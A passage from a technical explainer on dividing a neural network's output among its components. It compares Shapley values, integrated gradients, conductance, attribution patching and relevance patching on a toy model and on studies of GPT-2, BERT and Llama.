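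Ghorbani and Zou introduced two shortcuts. In the first, they go through each order backwards, removing components from the intact model, and stop once performance falls below a threshold. They assume that the remaining components add almost nothing to a model that no longer works. In the second, they keep a confidence interval for each component and continue sampling only those that might still move into or out of the top 100. In a small image network, each shortcut reduced the computation about tenfold. The values from the second had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

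Both shortcuts give up exact completeness, since the averages no longer cover the same full orders for every component. Stopping early can also bring back some of the error of removal effects. It can bias the result against redundant components, which contribute only after their partners have been removed. Suppose the toy model's components are scattered through a long list of inactive ones, and the analyst averages only over the first half of the removals. When A is removed in that half, B has already been removed in a quarter of cases on average, so A's share is 1 instead of 2. When C is removed, D is still present in three quarters of cases, so C's share is 2.25 instead of 1.5.

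### Filters, heads and parts of heads

Neuron Shapley was an early attempt to compute these values for a large network. In 2020 Ghorbani and Zou applied it to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, each of which responds to a visual pattern. They treated a filter as absent by fixing its output at its mean, and used the classifier's accuracy as the score.

Accuracy depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the ten with the highest values lowered it from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were ranked by conductance, a gradient-based method, about twice as many had to be removed to reduce accuracy to chance.

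The researchers also used the values to repair models without retraining:

- A network that identified gender from photographs was right for only 54.7% of Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on a balanced test set raised this to 81.9%, and average accuracy on that set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%.
- Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 cut the success rate of an attack that alters images imperceptibly from nearly 100% to 0.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou warn that a new attack designed for the edited network would still work.

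These experiments support the ranking well, but they don't test whether a filter with twice the value of another contributed twice as much.

In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) applied the method to the 144 attention heads in each of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The score was accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, measured separately for 67 grammatical constructions. They then grouped the constructions by which heads contributed to them. Six of the ten groups were largely the same in both models, and they often matched categories that linguists use. They also removed BERT's ten most important heads for one construction at a time. For three of those six groups, this reduced accuracy significantly more on other constructions in the group than on constructions outside it.

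They stopped sampling once they had established, with 90% confidence, whether a head's value was positive or negative. That is enough to decide which heads help, but it can leave the size of a head's share very uncertain. They also skipped coalitions with fewer than half the heads, and redundant heads get much of their credit from those coalitions.

Exact values are practical when there are few players. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide a single head's contribution among its three inputs. The query determines what the head looks for, the keys determine which positions match, and the values are what it copies from them. Each input comes from either the original or the altered prompt, so there are eight combinations. If s is the head's contribution for a given set of original inputs, the query's share is

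φ_Q = ⅓[s(Q) − s(∅)] + ⅙[s(QK) − s(K)] + ⅙[s(QV) − s(V)] + ⅓[s(QKV) − s(KV)]

The three shares sum to s(QKV) − s(∅). In GPT-2 small, most of the name-movers' contribution came from their queries, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads act by writing into those queries. For the S-inhibition heads, the keys had the largest share. This result is harder to interpret, because s measures only how far a head's own output points towards the right answer, and these heads affect the model's output mostly through the name-movers.

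### Reporting interactions instead of dividing them

Splitting dividends equally gives each component a single number but hides the reason for it. A's share of 2 comes from overlap and C's share of 1.5 from joint necessity, but only the dividends of −4 and 3 show this. An auditor could report the dividends instead, but n components can have up to 2^n − 1 of them.

Interaction indices limit the list to sets of a chosen size, usually pairs, and differ in how they treat larger sets. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, collect formulas for several:

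- The Shapley-Taylor index for pairs gives each single component its own dividend and spreads the dividends of larger sets over the pairs inside them. It is complete, and in the toy model it reproduces the dividends exactly. For the odd-number function, it gives each component 1 and each pair −2 + 4/3 = −2/3, which sum to 1. The three-way effect is still in the total, but it now looks like part of the pairwise effects.
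- The Shapley interaction index gives each pair in that function −2 + 4/2 = 0, so it reports no pairwise interaction at all. It is also a mistake to add its pair terms to the Shapley values, which already include them. In the toy model this would give 9.2 − 4 + 3 = 8.2.

ProxySPEX, a method from Butler and colleagues, searches for important interactions without testing every set of components. It runs the model with random subsets of components switched off, trains decision trees to predict the score, and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works best if interactions among many components come with smaller interactions among some of the same components, a pattern Butler and colleagues found for words and image patches.

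They applied it to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, three layers at a time, with accuracy on multiple-choice history questions as the score. They used the results to choose which heads to keep. The models pruned this way were more accurate than those pruned with a linear model that gave each head one number, and than the best of 5,000 random choices of heads.

In later layers, interactions accounted for more of the variation in the score, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Some of this may come from using accuracy as the score, which creates interactions even between components whose effects on the logits are additive. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores.

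MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris propose attributing part of a score to interactions between components, as well as to the components themselves. They break the score into its average over a reference distribution, a term for each component, a term for each pair, and so on. These terms sum to the score, but they depend on the reference distribution. For 3·C·D, a baseline of zero assigns the whole 3 to the pair. If C and D are instead each independently on in half of the reference prompts, the average is 0.75, and C, D and their interaction each get 0.75.

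They point out that leaving out interactions means assuming they are zero. For researchers who don't want to use the full framework, they suggest comparing the effect of removing a group of components with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. In the longer term, they hope to detect unsafe behavior in deployed models by looking for interactions that didn't occur on well-supervised data.

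### Objections

Most coalitions put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. The Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight, so about half of a head's value comes from models with more than half of the other heads at baseline. Fekete and Bjerva acknowledge that this makes a head's importance hard to separate from the damage done by setting heads to zero.

In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 small, the 118 heads outside the Mary-and-John circuit contribute 1.44 when the circuit is running and about −1.08 when it is off. If the circuit and the remaining heads are the only two players, the Shapley value assigns the remaining heads the average of these numbers, 0.18, and the circuit 3.50. These shares correctly sum to 3.68, but 0.18 is far from the remaining heads' contribution in either case, and the model never runs without its circuit in ordinary use.

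One reply is to choose more realistic replacement values. Copying them from other prompts makes each value realistic, but the combination may still be unrealistic. Drawing the absent values from cases that match the present ones keeps the combination realistic too, but it can give credit to an input the model ignores. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives the example of a model for hiring furniture movers that accepts every man and ignores lifting ability. In the data, all the good lifters are men, so lifting ability predicts the model's decision. For a man who lifts well, the method gives sex and lifting ability equal shares of 0.05. For an auditor who wants to know what to edit, this seems worse than an unrealistic coalition.

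Another objection is that the Shapley value can give a redundant component more credit than one whose removal changes the output. A's share is 2 and C's is 1.5, but removing A changes nothing, while removing C lowers the output by 3. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) divides credit in the same way among language models that work on programming problems. A coalition succeeds if any member can solve the problem, so all the models that can solve it share the credit equally. A model that solves only problems that others also solve still gets a positive share, even though the system would solve the same problems without it.

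*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average with the minimum, so a component counts as needed only if it adds something to every coalition. This correctly marks A and B as individually dispensable, but it would wrongly mark C as dispensable too, because C adds nothing without D and so scores zero. The method assumes that a component that adds nothing to one coalition adds nothing to any larger one, and jointly necessary components violate this assumption. Zheng and Raskutti suggest extending the method to attention heads and circuits, where the assumption looks doubtful.

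A simpler remedy is to report the removal effect beside the Shapley value. A has a Shapley value of 2 and a removal effect of 0, so an auditor can see that A took part in producing the output but that removing it alone won't change the output. Dixit and colleagues likewise note that we can't determine the overlap between components from their individual shares, and they recommend analyzing pairs.

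The most basic limitation is that the axioms determine how to divide a game's value but not which game to use. Merrick and Taly compared four methods that all use the Shapley formula and differ only in how they fill in absent features. For a model that hires only men who lift well, and a male applicant who lifts well, one method assigned 0.028 to sex and 0.472 to lifting ability. Another assigned 0.375 to each. Both divisions satisfy the axioms because each method defines a different game.

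The same choice arises inside networks, where "present" can mean two things. Recall the version of the toy model in which B stays at 0 while A is on and rises to 4 only if someone removes A. If the components in a coalition are held at their recorded values, B is always 0, so A gets the whole 4. If they are instead left to run, as in Neuron Shapley, B alone is worth 4, and each gets 2. The first game divides responsibility for what happened on this prompt. The second describes what the components are able to do, and its shares can include credit for a backup that never acted. (Components in different layers raise further problems, which Shapley values on graphs try to address.)

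Shapley values can also be computed from the wrong model's output. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) computed Shapley values for learned features in GPT-2 small, but the values divided the output of a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict a film review's sentiment from those features. Xie and Al-Moubayed then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

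Across 116 features, the size of the Shapley values had a rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, and their signs had no reliable relationship. For one of the two probes, the Shapley values and two gradient-based methods ranked the features similarly, with pairwise correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods was little evidence that any of them described GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed treat this as a weakness of the attribution methods, but a mismatch between the games could explain at least part of it, because the Shapley values divided the probe's output and the axioms don't require GPT-2 to use the features in the same way.

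## Integrating gradients along a path

In the Shapley calculation, components switch one at a time from their baseline values straight to their actual values. Path attribution instead moves them gradually, usually all together, and adds up gradients along the way. Backpropagation, the procedure used to get gradients during training, computes the gradient for every component in one backward pass, so path attribution remains practical even with tens of thousands of components.

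### Why a single gradient fails

The gradient of Y with respect to a component is the rate at which Y changes as that component's value changes slightly. The simplest gradient-based score multiplies this rate by the component's whole change:

score of i = (actual value of i − baseline value of i) × gradient of Y with respect to i

With a baseline of zero, this score is activation times gradient. It assumes the gradient is constant from the baseline to the actual value. The table applies the score to the toy model, Y = min(4, A + B) + 3·C·D + E, with the gradient taken at each end. The last column gives the shares under integrated gradients, derived below.

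| Component | Gradient at the actual values | Gradient at the baseline | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| E | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Sum | 8.2 | 12.2 | 9.2 |

At the actual values, A + B is 10, above the ceiling of 4, so a slight change in A or B has no effect on the output and both score zero. The gradients at the baseline are unaffected by the ceiling, so with them A scores 6 and B scores 4, although together they can add only 4 to the output.

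The first column happens to equal the five removal effects. If B were 1 instead of 4, removing A would lower Y by 3, but the gradient at the actual values would still give A zero.

The same problem arises in accounting. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm that buys a good abroad, so its spending is the amount times the price times the exchange rate. Suppose the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by its gradient at the final values assigns 18, 82.5 and 30 to the three causes, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86.

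### Adding up gradients along a straight line

The remedy is to keep updating the gradient on the way. Let α run from 0 to 1, and let every component move at a constant rate from its baseline (α = 0) to its actual value (α = 1). Write Δᵢ for component i's whole change and gᵢ(α) for the gradient of Y with respect to i at that point of the journey. By the chain rule,

rate of change of Y at α = sum over i of gᵢ(α) × Δᵢ

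Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives Y with every component at its actual value minus Y at baseline, which is the total change. The right side splits into one term per component:

share of i = Δᵢ × average of gᵢ(α) over the path

Integrating gradients along a path gives shares that sum to the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues named this method integrated gradients in 2017 and used it to divide a prediction among a network's inputs. It corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*.

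In the toy model, A + B is 10α, which reaches the ceiling of 4 at α = 0.4. The gradient with respect to A is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.4 and A's share is 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. B's share is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The gradient with respect to C is 3·D, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. The gradient with respect to D is 3·C, which also averages 1.5. The gradient with respect to E is always 1, so E gets 2.2.

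A program can evaluate the gradient only at a limited number of points, so completeness is approximate. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end, which makes the error shrink with the square of the number of steps. In the toy model with five steps, gradients at the ends would give C and D 1.8 each, while midpoints give the correct 1.5. An analyst can detect too few steps by comparing the sum of the shares with the total change.

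### Every path gives its own division

The components could also take another path from baseline to actual values. Completeness holds on any path, because the changes in Y along it add up to the difference in Y between its ends. But the division of credit depends on the path. If A rises to 6 before B starts, Y reaches the ceiling while only A is moving, so A gets 4 and B gets 0. If B rises first, the shares are reversed.

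When a path raises one component at a time, each component's credit equals what switching it on adds to the output. Averaging these credits over all possible orders gives the Shapley value, which is 2 each for A and B. The straight-line path gives 2.4 to A and 1.6 to B.

For C, D and E, the two methods agree. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the methods agree for every choice of baseline and actual values if and only if the score is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one. A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no component appears twice in the same product, like 3·C·D. An additively separable function is a sum of terms that each depend on only one component.

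Integrating gradients gives the same attributions as the Shapley value for products. If k components rise together from 0 to 1 and α is their shared value, the gradient of their product with respect to any one of them is α to the power k − 1, which averages 1/k over the path. Each component therefore gets an equal share of the product, as it does when the Shapley value splits a dividend. The ceiling in min(4, A + B) makes that function neither multilinear nor separable, so the two methods disagree there.

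The game theorist Guillermo Owen showed that integrating a different function along a straight line still gives any Shapley value. His function is the expected score when each component independently takes its actual value with some probability and its baseline value otherwise. For A and B, with probabilities p and q, it is 4p + 4q − 4pq. At p = q = ½ it equals 3, but the toy model with A and B at half their values gives min(4, 3 + 2) = 4. So the Shapley value uses only the scores with each component at its actual value or at baseline, while integrated gradients uses the values in between.

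A continuum connects the two. Suppose A rises in two steps of 3 and B in two steps of 2. Averaging over all orders of these four steps gives A 2.33 and B 1.67. Sun and Sundararajan point out that as the steps shrink, nearly all such routes stay close to the straight line, so the average approaches 2.4 for A and 1.6 for B.

Different axioms from cost sharing support the straight line and the Shapley-based rule. One axiom requires that if a cost depends only on total demand, each customer's share must be proportional to that customer's demand. This selects the straight line. The Shapley-based rule follows from a set of axioms that includes monotonicity, under which a customer who demands more never pays less. Proportionality seems less compelling for a network. If A were 60 instead of 6, the straight line would give A 3.75 and B only 0.25, even though B could still reach the ceiling by itself.

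A better argument for the straight line is that a layer's activations form a vector, which we can describe in many coordinate systems. Suppose one axis points along the vector's overall change. The other coordinates are then the same at both ends of the path, so they should get no credit. A straight line gives them none, but a path that raises A and then B changes them along the way and may give them credit. This matters more for directions and learned features than for attention heads, which the architecture already separates.

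Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness and three other axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this is false for neural networks. The claim relies on a theorem from cost sharing, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so the axioms also allow paths on which a component reverses direction. Lundstrom and colleagues restore the result by adding an axiom that rules out negative shares when the output never decreases as the components move from their baseline to their actual values.

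### Conductance

So far the components have moved at rates the analyst chose. Inside a network, one can instead move the input along a straight line and let the components follow. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, did this and called the resulting share conductance, because it measures how much of the input's attribution flows through a neuron:

conductance of j = integral over α of gⱼ(α) × (rate of change of j at α)

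Dhamdhere and colleagues originally wrote it as a sum over every input, which was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje derived the simpler form above in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018). A program multiplies the gradient at each step by the component's change during that step, then adds up the results.

The proof of completeness is the same as before, but it requires all information from input to output to pass through the given layer, so that Y depends on the input only through the layer's components. By the chain rule, the rate of change of Y is then the sum, over the components j in that layer, of gⱼ(α) times the rate of change of j. Integrating both sides shows that the conductances sum to the total change in Y. If some information bypasses the layer, as it does around a layer of attention heads in a transformer, the chain rule has another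 term that belongs to none of the layer's components.

Components inside a network rarely change at a constant rate along the input path. Suppose that in the toy model C equals α, but D lags behind and equals α². Both still go from 0 to 1. C's conductance is the integral of 3α², which is 1, and D's is the integral of 3α × 2α, which is 2. D's is larger because D rises mostly when C is already large. Conductance thus depends on when the components change along the path as well as on their values at its two ends.

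Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance in 2018 on an image classifier with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 images, they scored the filters, took the ten highest and compared their scores with how much the predicted label's score fell when they ablated each filter alone. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for a method that averages gradients without multiplying by the activation's change, and 0.07 for the activation itself.

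They attribute that last result to the test, because removing filters one at a time is much like measuring a gradient. The toy model supports this explanation. In that model, activation times gradient matches the removal effects perfectly but assigns zero to both A and B. The shares from integrated gradients sum to the right total, but their correlation with the removal effects is −0.48.

Removing filters in order of conductance changed the predicted label after 3.7 filters on average, and took more than ten filters for only three images. Removing the top ten filters by averaged gradient alone changed the label for just five images. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't report this test for activation times gradient, the closest competing method, but they do compare it with conductance for selecting filters to use in new classifiers that distinguish five labels. With five filters, accuracy averaged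 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With 20, the averages were closer, at 88% and 84%.

Completeness applies to the whole layer, so it doesn't guarantee that a subset's shares predict the effect of removing that subset. In the toy model, A and C have integrated-gradient shares of 2.4 and 1.5, but removing both lowers Y by 3 instead of 3.9. Shrikumar and colleagues measured such errors in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, removing a tenth of a layer's neurons at a time. Conductance did no better than a single gradient. DeepLIFT, an older method that is also complete but uses fixed rules instead of an integral, had an error 43% lower in one layer and 8% lower in another. However, DeepLIFT can give different shares to two networks that compute the same function.

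### Attribution patching

In language models, gradients mostly serve to approximate patching experiments that would take too many runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of replacing a component's value with its value on another prompt:

estimated effect = (value on the other prompt − value on the original) × gradient on the original prompt

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Reversing the sign of the result gives an estimate of the removal effect. Edge attribution patching applies the same method to connections, multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient with respect to the receiver's input. It can score every connection in GPT-2 small at once.

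Even perfect estimates of removal effects would not be complete, since those effects don't sum to the total change. The estimates can also be badly wrong, for the same reasons that a single gradient fails. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in an example on GPT-2.

The errors can be partly corrected because they follow patterns. On a single prompt, many have the same sign, so Zhang and colleagues measure a small sample of components exactly and shift the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. They use the rest of their compute to measure the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same total compute only to measure the components with the largest estimates. A component's error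 also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. On factual completion, estimating this recurring error from some prompts and correcting for it on others cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) combined edge attribution patching with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It blends the two prompts' token embeddings in different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. Five blends were enough in their tests. The method also makes KL divergence usable as a score. This divergence is at its minimum of zero for the intact model, so every gradient there is zero and ordinary attribution patching assigns zero to every edge.

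On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits built from EAP-IG scores reproduced the model's behavior at least as well as those built from single gradients. Circuits built from exact patching effects sometimes did better than both.

### Averaging the gradient first

EAP-IG resembles conductance but changes the order of two operations. Conductance multiplies the gradient by the component's change at each step and adds up the products. EAP-IG averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the total change. The two methods give the same result if the component changes at a constant rate or its gradient is constant.

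Otherwise completeness fails. In the example where C equals α and D equals α², the average gradient is 1 with respect to C and 1.5 with respect to D. Each component changes by 1 in total, so their shares are 1 and 1.5, which sum to 2.5 instead of 3. If D instead rises early, as the square root of α, the shares are 2 and 1.5 and sum to 3.5. For each component, the error equals the covariance along the path between its gradient and its rate of change, and taking more steps doesn't remove it.

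*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, states that EAP-IG satisfies completeness. This is true for the input embeddings, which change at a constant rate, but not in general for components inside the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes EAP-IG's integral as misspecified, but as a reasonable approximation to conductance when components change at a fairly steady rate. Conductance needs only the activations at each step in addition to the gradients, but Arora and colleagues note that recent benchmarks don't include it.

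Another variant moves a single component from its baseline value to its actual value while everything else runs on the original prompt. Integrating the gradient along this path gives the difference in Y between its ends, which is the component's removal effect. With enough steps, the method therefore gives A and B zero and C and D 3 each, for a sum of 8.2. A paper's use of "integrated gradients" doesn't guarantee that its shares are complete, so readers need to know what was moved along the path.

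### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass of attribution patching but change the rules for computing the gradient. Their method, relevance patching, treats several quantities as constants at the values they have on the prompt:

- the number by which a normalization step divides
- the attention weights, so that a head just adds up the values it copies
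- the ratio of an activation function's output to its input

Where the network multiplies two varying quantities, the method halves the gradient to each.

The backward pass then computes gradients for a simplified copy of the model whose only remaining nonlinearity is multiplication. For a linear function with no constant term, the inputs times their gradients sum to the output. For a product of two quantities, they sum to twice the output, as 3·C·D did in the first column of the table, and halving the gradient corrects this. Arora and colleagues use these facts to prove that relevance patching is complete without integration.

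Applying the rules to the toy model gives the same shares as integrated gradients. The ceiling turns an input of 10 into an output of 4, a ratio of 0.4. Holding this ratio constant gives A 2.4 and B 1.6, and halving gives C and D 1.5 each.

This agreement depends on the example. For a product of three components, C, D and F, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each component one third. If the network computes the product as (C·D)·F, relevance patching gives F one half and C and D one quarter each. If the network computes it as C·(D·F), C gets one half and D and F get one quarter each. The shares from relevance patching therefore depend on how the network is written as well as on what it computes.

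The guarantee also applies to the copy. As Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ADAG*, which automates the description of circuits, the copy's output matches the real model's on the given prompt. The outputs may differ after a change. If we set A to zero, the ceiling term becomes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 in the copy but stays at 4 in the toy model.

For the same reason, completeness can fail when the baseline isn't zero. In the earlier case where B is always 4, including at baseline, the total change is 5.2. Multiplying the components' changes by the copy's gradients gives 2.4 for A, 0 for B, 1.5 each for C and D, and 2.2 for E. These sum to 7.6 instead of 5.2 because A gets 2.4 when it should get nothing. Relevance patching typically compares two prompts, so its users can't assume that the shares add up to the difference between the two outputs.

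Relevance patching can estimate patching effects far better than a single gradient can. Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Relevance patching also holds attention weights constant, which is a drawback on this task because the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name-mover heads attend, and the method gives them no credit for that.

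The method's two claimed advantages conflict somewhat. In the toy model, exact removal effects sum to 8.2 and complete shares sum to 9.2, so no method can produce both when components interact in this way. We can't tell from a high correlation which one the method produces, because doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

### Whether completeness is worth having

Some interpretability researchers prefer integrated gradients largely because it is complete. They argue that scores aren't really attributions unless their total is fixed, because otherwise the same effect could be credited several times. Integrated gradients can also take much less computation than ablating each component in turn when scoring every connection between two large layers. Ablation is faster for testing a single component, since it takes one forward pass.

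Skeptics reply that they don't need completeness, and that perhaps no sensible method can have it. They also question why gradients near the baseline should matter. In the toy model, A's entire 2.4 comes from the first 40% of the path, where every component is at less than half its actual value. The model may never be in such a state on a real prompt. The same objection applies to the Shapley value.

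The skeptics seem right about rankings. Arora and colleagues compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using a benchmark score that measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's behavior. Zero is perfect, and random selection scored 0.74. Averaged over five tasks, ordinary edge attribution patching and the best version of relevance patching both scored 0.08, EAP-IG scored 0.10, and the variant that moves activations scored 0.16. Using a single gradient worked as well here as the more elaborate methods. But none of these methods guarantees complete shares for the components tested, so the comparison is weak evidence about conductance.

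Different methods may also select mostly the same components. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked neurons in Pythia-1B, a small language model, by relevance patching and by integrated gradients over individual layers' activations. The two rankings shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and both had all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35.

Completeness is also hard to maintain beyond one layer and one prompt. With mean baselines, calculations for successive layers can start from different baselines and divide different totals, because a layer's average output generally differs from its output at its average input. Suppose C and D are both on in half of the prompts and both off in the rest. The average of 3·C·D is 1.5, but its value at the average C and D is 0.75. Averaging signed shares over prompts preserves completeness but lets positive and negative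 contributions cancel. Taking their root mean square avoids the cancellation, but the results no longer sum to the average total change.

An auditor who reports percentages needs a complete scheme and must also name the path. In the toy model, A accounts for 26% of the total change along the straight line, 22% under the Shapley value and 43% if A rises before B, even though all three schemes are complete and use the same score and baseline.

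## Counting components in different layers without counting twice

The shares calculated so far divide the toy model's total change among A to E, the five components that write to Y directly. An auditor may also want to know about U and V, the upstream components that drive those five. Putting all seven in one list counts some of the change twice, even if every share comes from a complete scheme.

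### Why a pooled list sums to too much

Suppose U and V move at a constant rate from baseline to their actual values, and the later components follow in proportion. Conductance, the path-based share for components inside a network, then gives A to E the same shares as integrated gradients did. One can also split each share according to the upstream component it came through:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
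|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through U | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Through V | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 9.2 |

The row totals are the shares of U and V, and the column totals are the shares of A to E. Both sets sum to 9.2 because they add the same five numbers. The shares of all seven components sum to 18.4 because every route from input to output passes through two of them and is therefore counted twice.

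A pooled list counts a route's credit once for every listed component on it. A route through a transformer may pass through a head in every layer or through none, so the pooled sum can be far above the total change or below it. Scaling the toy model's list down to 9.2 would make it sum to the total change, but would cut E's share from 24% to 12%, and each layer added to the list would cut it further.

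*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) found the same pattern in image classifiers. Activation times gradient, summed over a single layer, was close to the model's logit at nearly every layer except the earliest ones. Adding the sums from ten such layers would count roughly the same logit ten times.

Removal effects overlap even more. Removing U lowers Y by 5.2, removing V lowers it by 7, removing C or D lowers it by 3, removing E lowers it by 2.2, and removing A or B alone has no effect. These seven effects sum to 20.4. The 3 from C·D is counted four times because it depends on U, V, C and D. The 2.2 from E is counted twice, under U and E. The 4 from A and B is counted only once, under V, because removing V loses it, while A and B can each replace the other.

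### Cuts

A cut is a set of components and bypass connections that every route from input to output crosses exactly once. The toy model has four cuts made only of components: {U, V}, {A, B, C, D, E}, {U, A, B, D} and {V, C, E}. The last two mix layers, but their path shares still sum to 9.2. For {V, C, E}, the shares are 5.5, 1.5 and 2.2. A list can therefore include components from different layers without double counting, as long as no route passes through two of them. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) prove that path shares sum to the total change on every cut.

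The attention heads in one layer of a transformer form a cut only together with the residual stream, which carries information past them. If U also wrote 0.5 directly to Y, the total change would be 9.7, but A to E would still sum to 9.2, and the remaining 0.5 would belong to the direct path from U to Y.

In a real transformer, the bypass can carry most of the total. Liu and colleagues took an image classifier with 12 attention heads per layer and sorted its routes by whether they passed through or around the heads of two chosen layers. For photographs of pill bottles, routes that went around the heads of both layer 1 and layer 10 carried nearly the whole output, so a list of those 24 heads would leave most of it unexplained.

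The simplest way to avoid double counting is to report one cut at a time and say which one it is. An auditor who reports several should present them as alternative divisions of the same total. But each cut shows only part of the model, so the reader doesn't learn how U's 3.7 relates to E's 2.2.

With Shapley values, the slices can also contradict each other. Suppose a sixth downstream component, G, could reach the ceiling of 4 by itself, as A and B each can, and that another upstream component, T, drives it. On the downstream slice, A, B and G share the 4 equally, so A and B, which V drives, get 2.67 between them. On the upstream slice, V and T are interchangeable for this 4, so V gets only 2. Path shares can't be inconsistent in this way, because a component's share is the sum of the credit on the routes through it.

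### Making every component a player

Another remedy is to calculate Shapley values once, with all seven components as players. A component that is present runs on whatever input it receives, so E contributes its 2.2 only if U is also present.

| Component | Path share | Removal effect | Shapley value with seven players |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3.7 | 5.2 | 1.85 |
| V | 5.5 | 7 | 3.42 |
| A | 2.4 | 0 | 0.67 |
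| B | 1.6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| D | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| E | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.10 |
| Sum | 18.4 | 20.4 | 9.2 |

The shares are complete, but E has lost half of its credit to U. E does what it did before, and its share fell only because the analyst also listed U. If the analyst also listed a component that drives U, E's share would fall again, to 0.73. C and D each drop to 0.75 because four components now split the 3 from C and D. V gets two thirds of the 4 from A and B, since it adds that 4 whenever at least one of them comes before it in the order.

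If present components held their recorded values instead of running, U and V would get zero, because Y would then depend only on A to E.

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) describes the same difficulty for a model's inputs. In its example, adapted from Judea Pearl, a model predicts whether pavement is slippery from the season, whether it is raining, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet. The season affects the prediction only through the other inputs, so methods that vary each input independently give it no credit. Asymmetric Shapley values, which respect the causal order, give the season all the credit and the other inputs none. Causal Shapley values split the credit between the season and the inputs it influences, so an input can lose importance because its causes or effects are also included as inputs.

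### Crediting connections

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg propose crediting the connections between variables instead of the variables. A connection counts as absent when its receiver still uses the sender's baseline value. Their method, Shapley Flow, switches connections on in different orders and averages the change in output each connection causes.

The method keeps versions of three Shapley axioms and adds one called boundary consistency. A boundary is the paper's word for a cut, and the axiom requires a connection that belongs to two cuts to get the same credit on both. Without this axiom, describing the later part of a model in more detail could change the credit of earlier parts, as it did for V when T and G joined the model. Shapley Flow therefore uses only orders that are possible on every cut at once. In the toy model, a change in U travels all the way to the output before V changes,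 or the reverse.

The connections from U to C and E then get 1.5 and 2.2, and those from V to A, B and D get 2, 2 and 1.5. A component's credit is the sum of the credits on its outgoing connections, so U gets 3.7 and V gets 5.5. E gets 2.2 whether or not U is on the list. In the version with T and G, V and T each get 2 of the shared 4, and V's 2 is split evenly between A and B.

Adding U's credit to E's is still a mistake, because the 2.2 on the connection from U to E is the same 2.2 that appears on the connection from E to Y. In this scheme, credit can be measured at any point along a path but should be counted only once.

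Wang, Wiens and Lundberg designed the method for causal graphs of input variables, which usually have few connections. Even GPT-2 small has far too many connections to average over every permitted order, so an analyst would have to average over a sample of orders.

### Crediting whole routes

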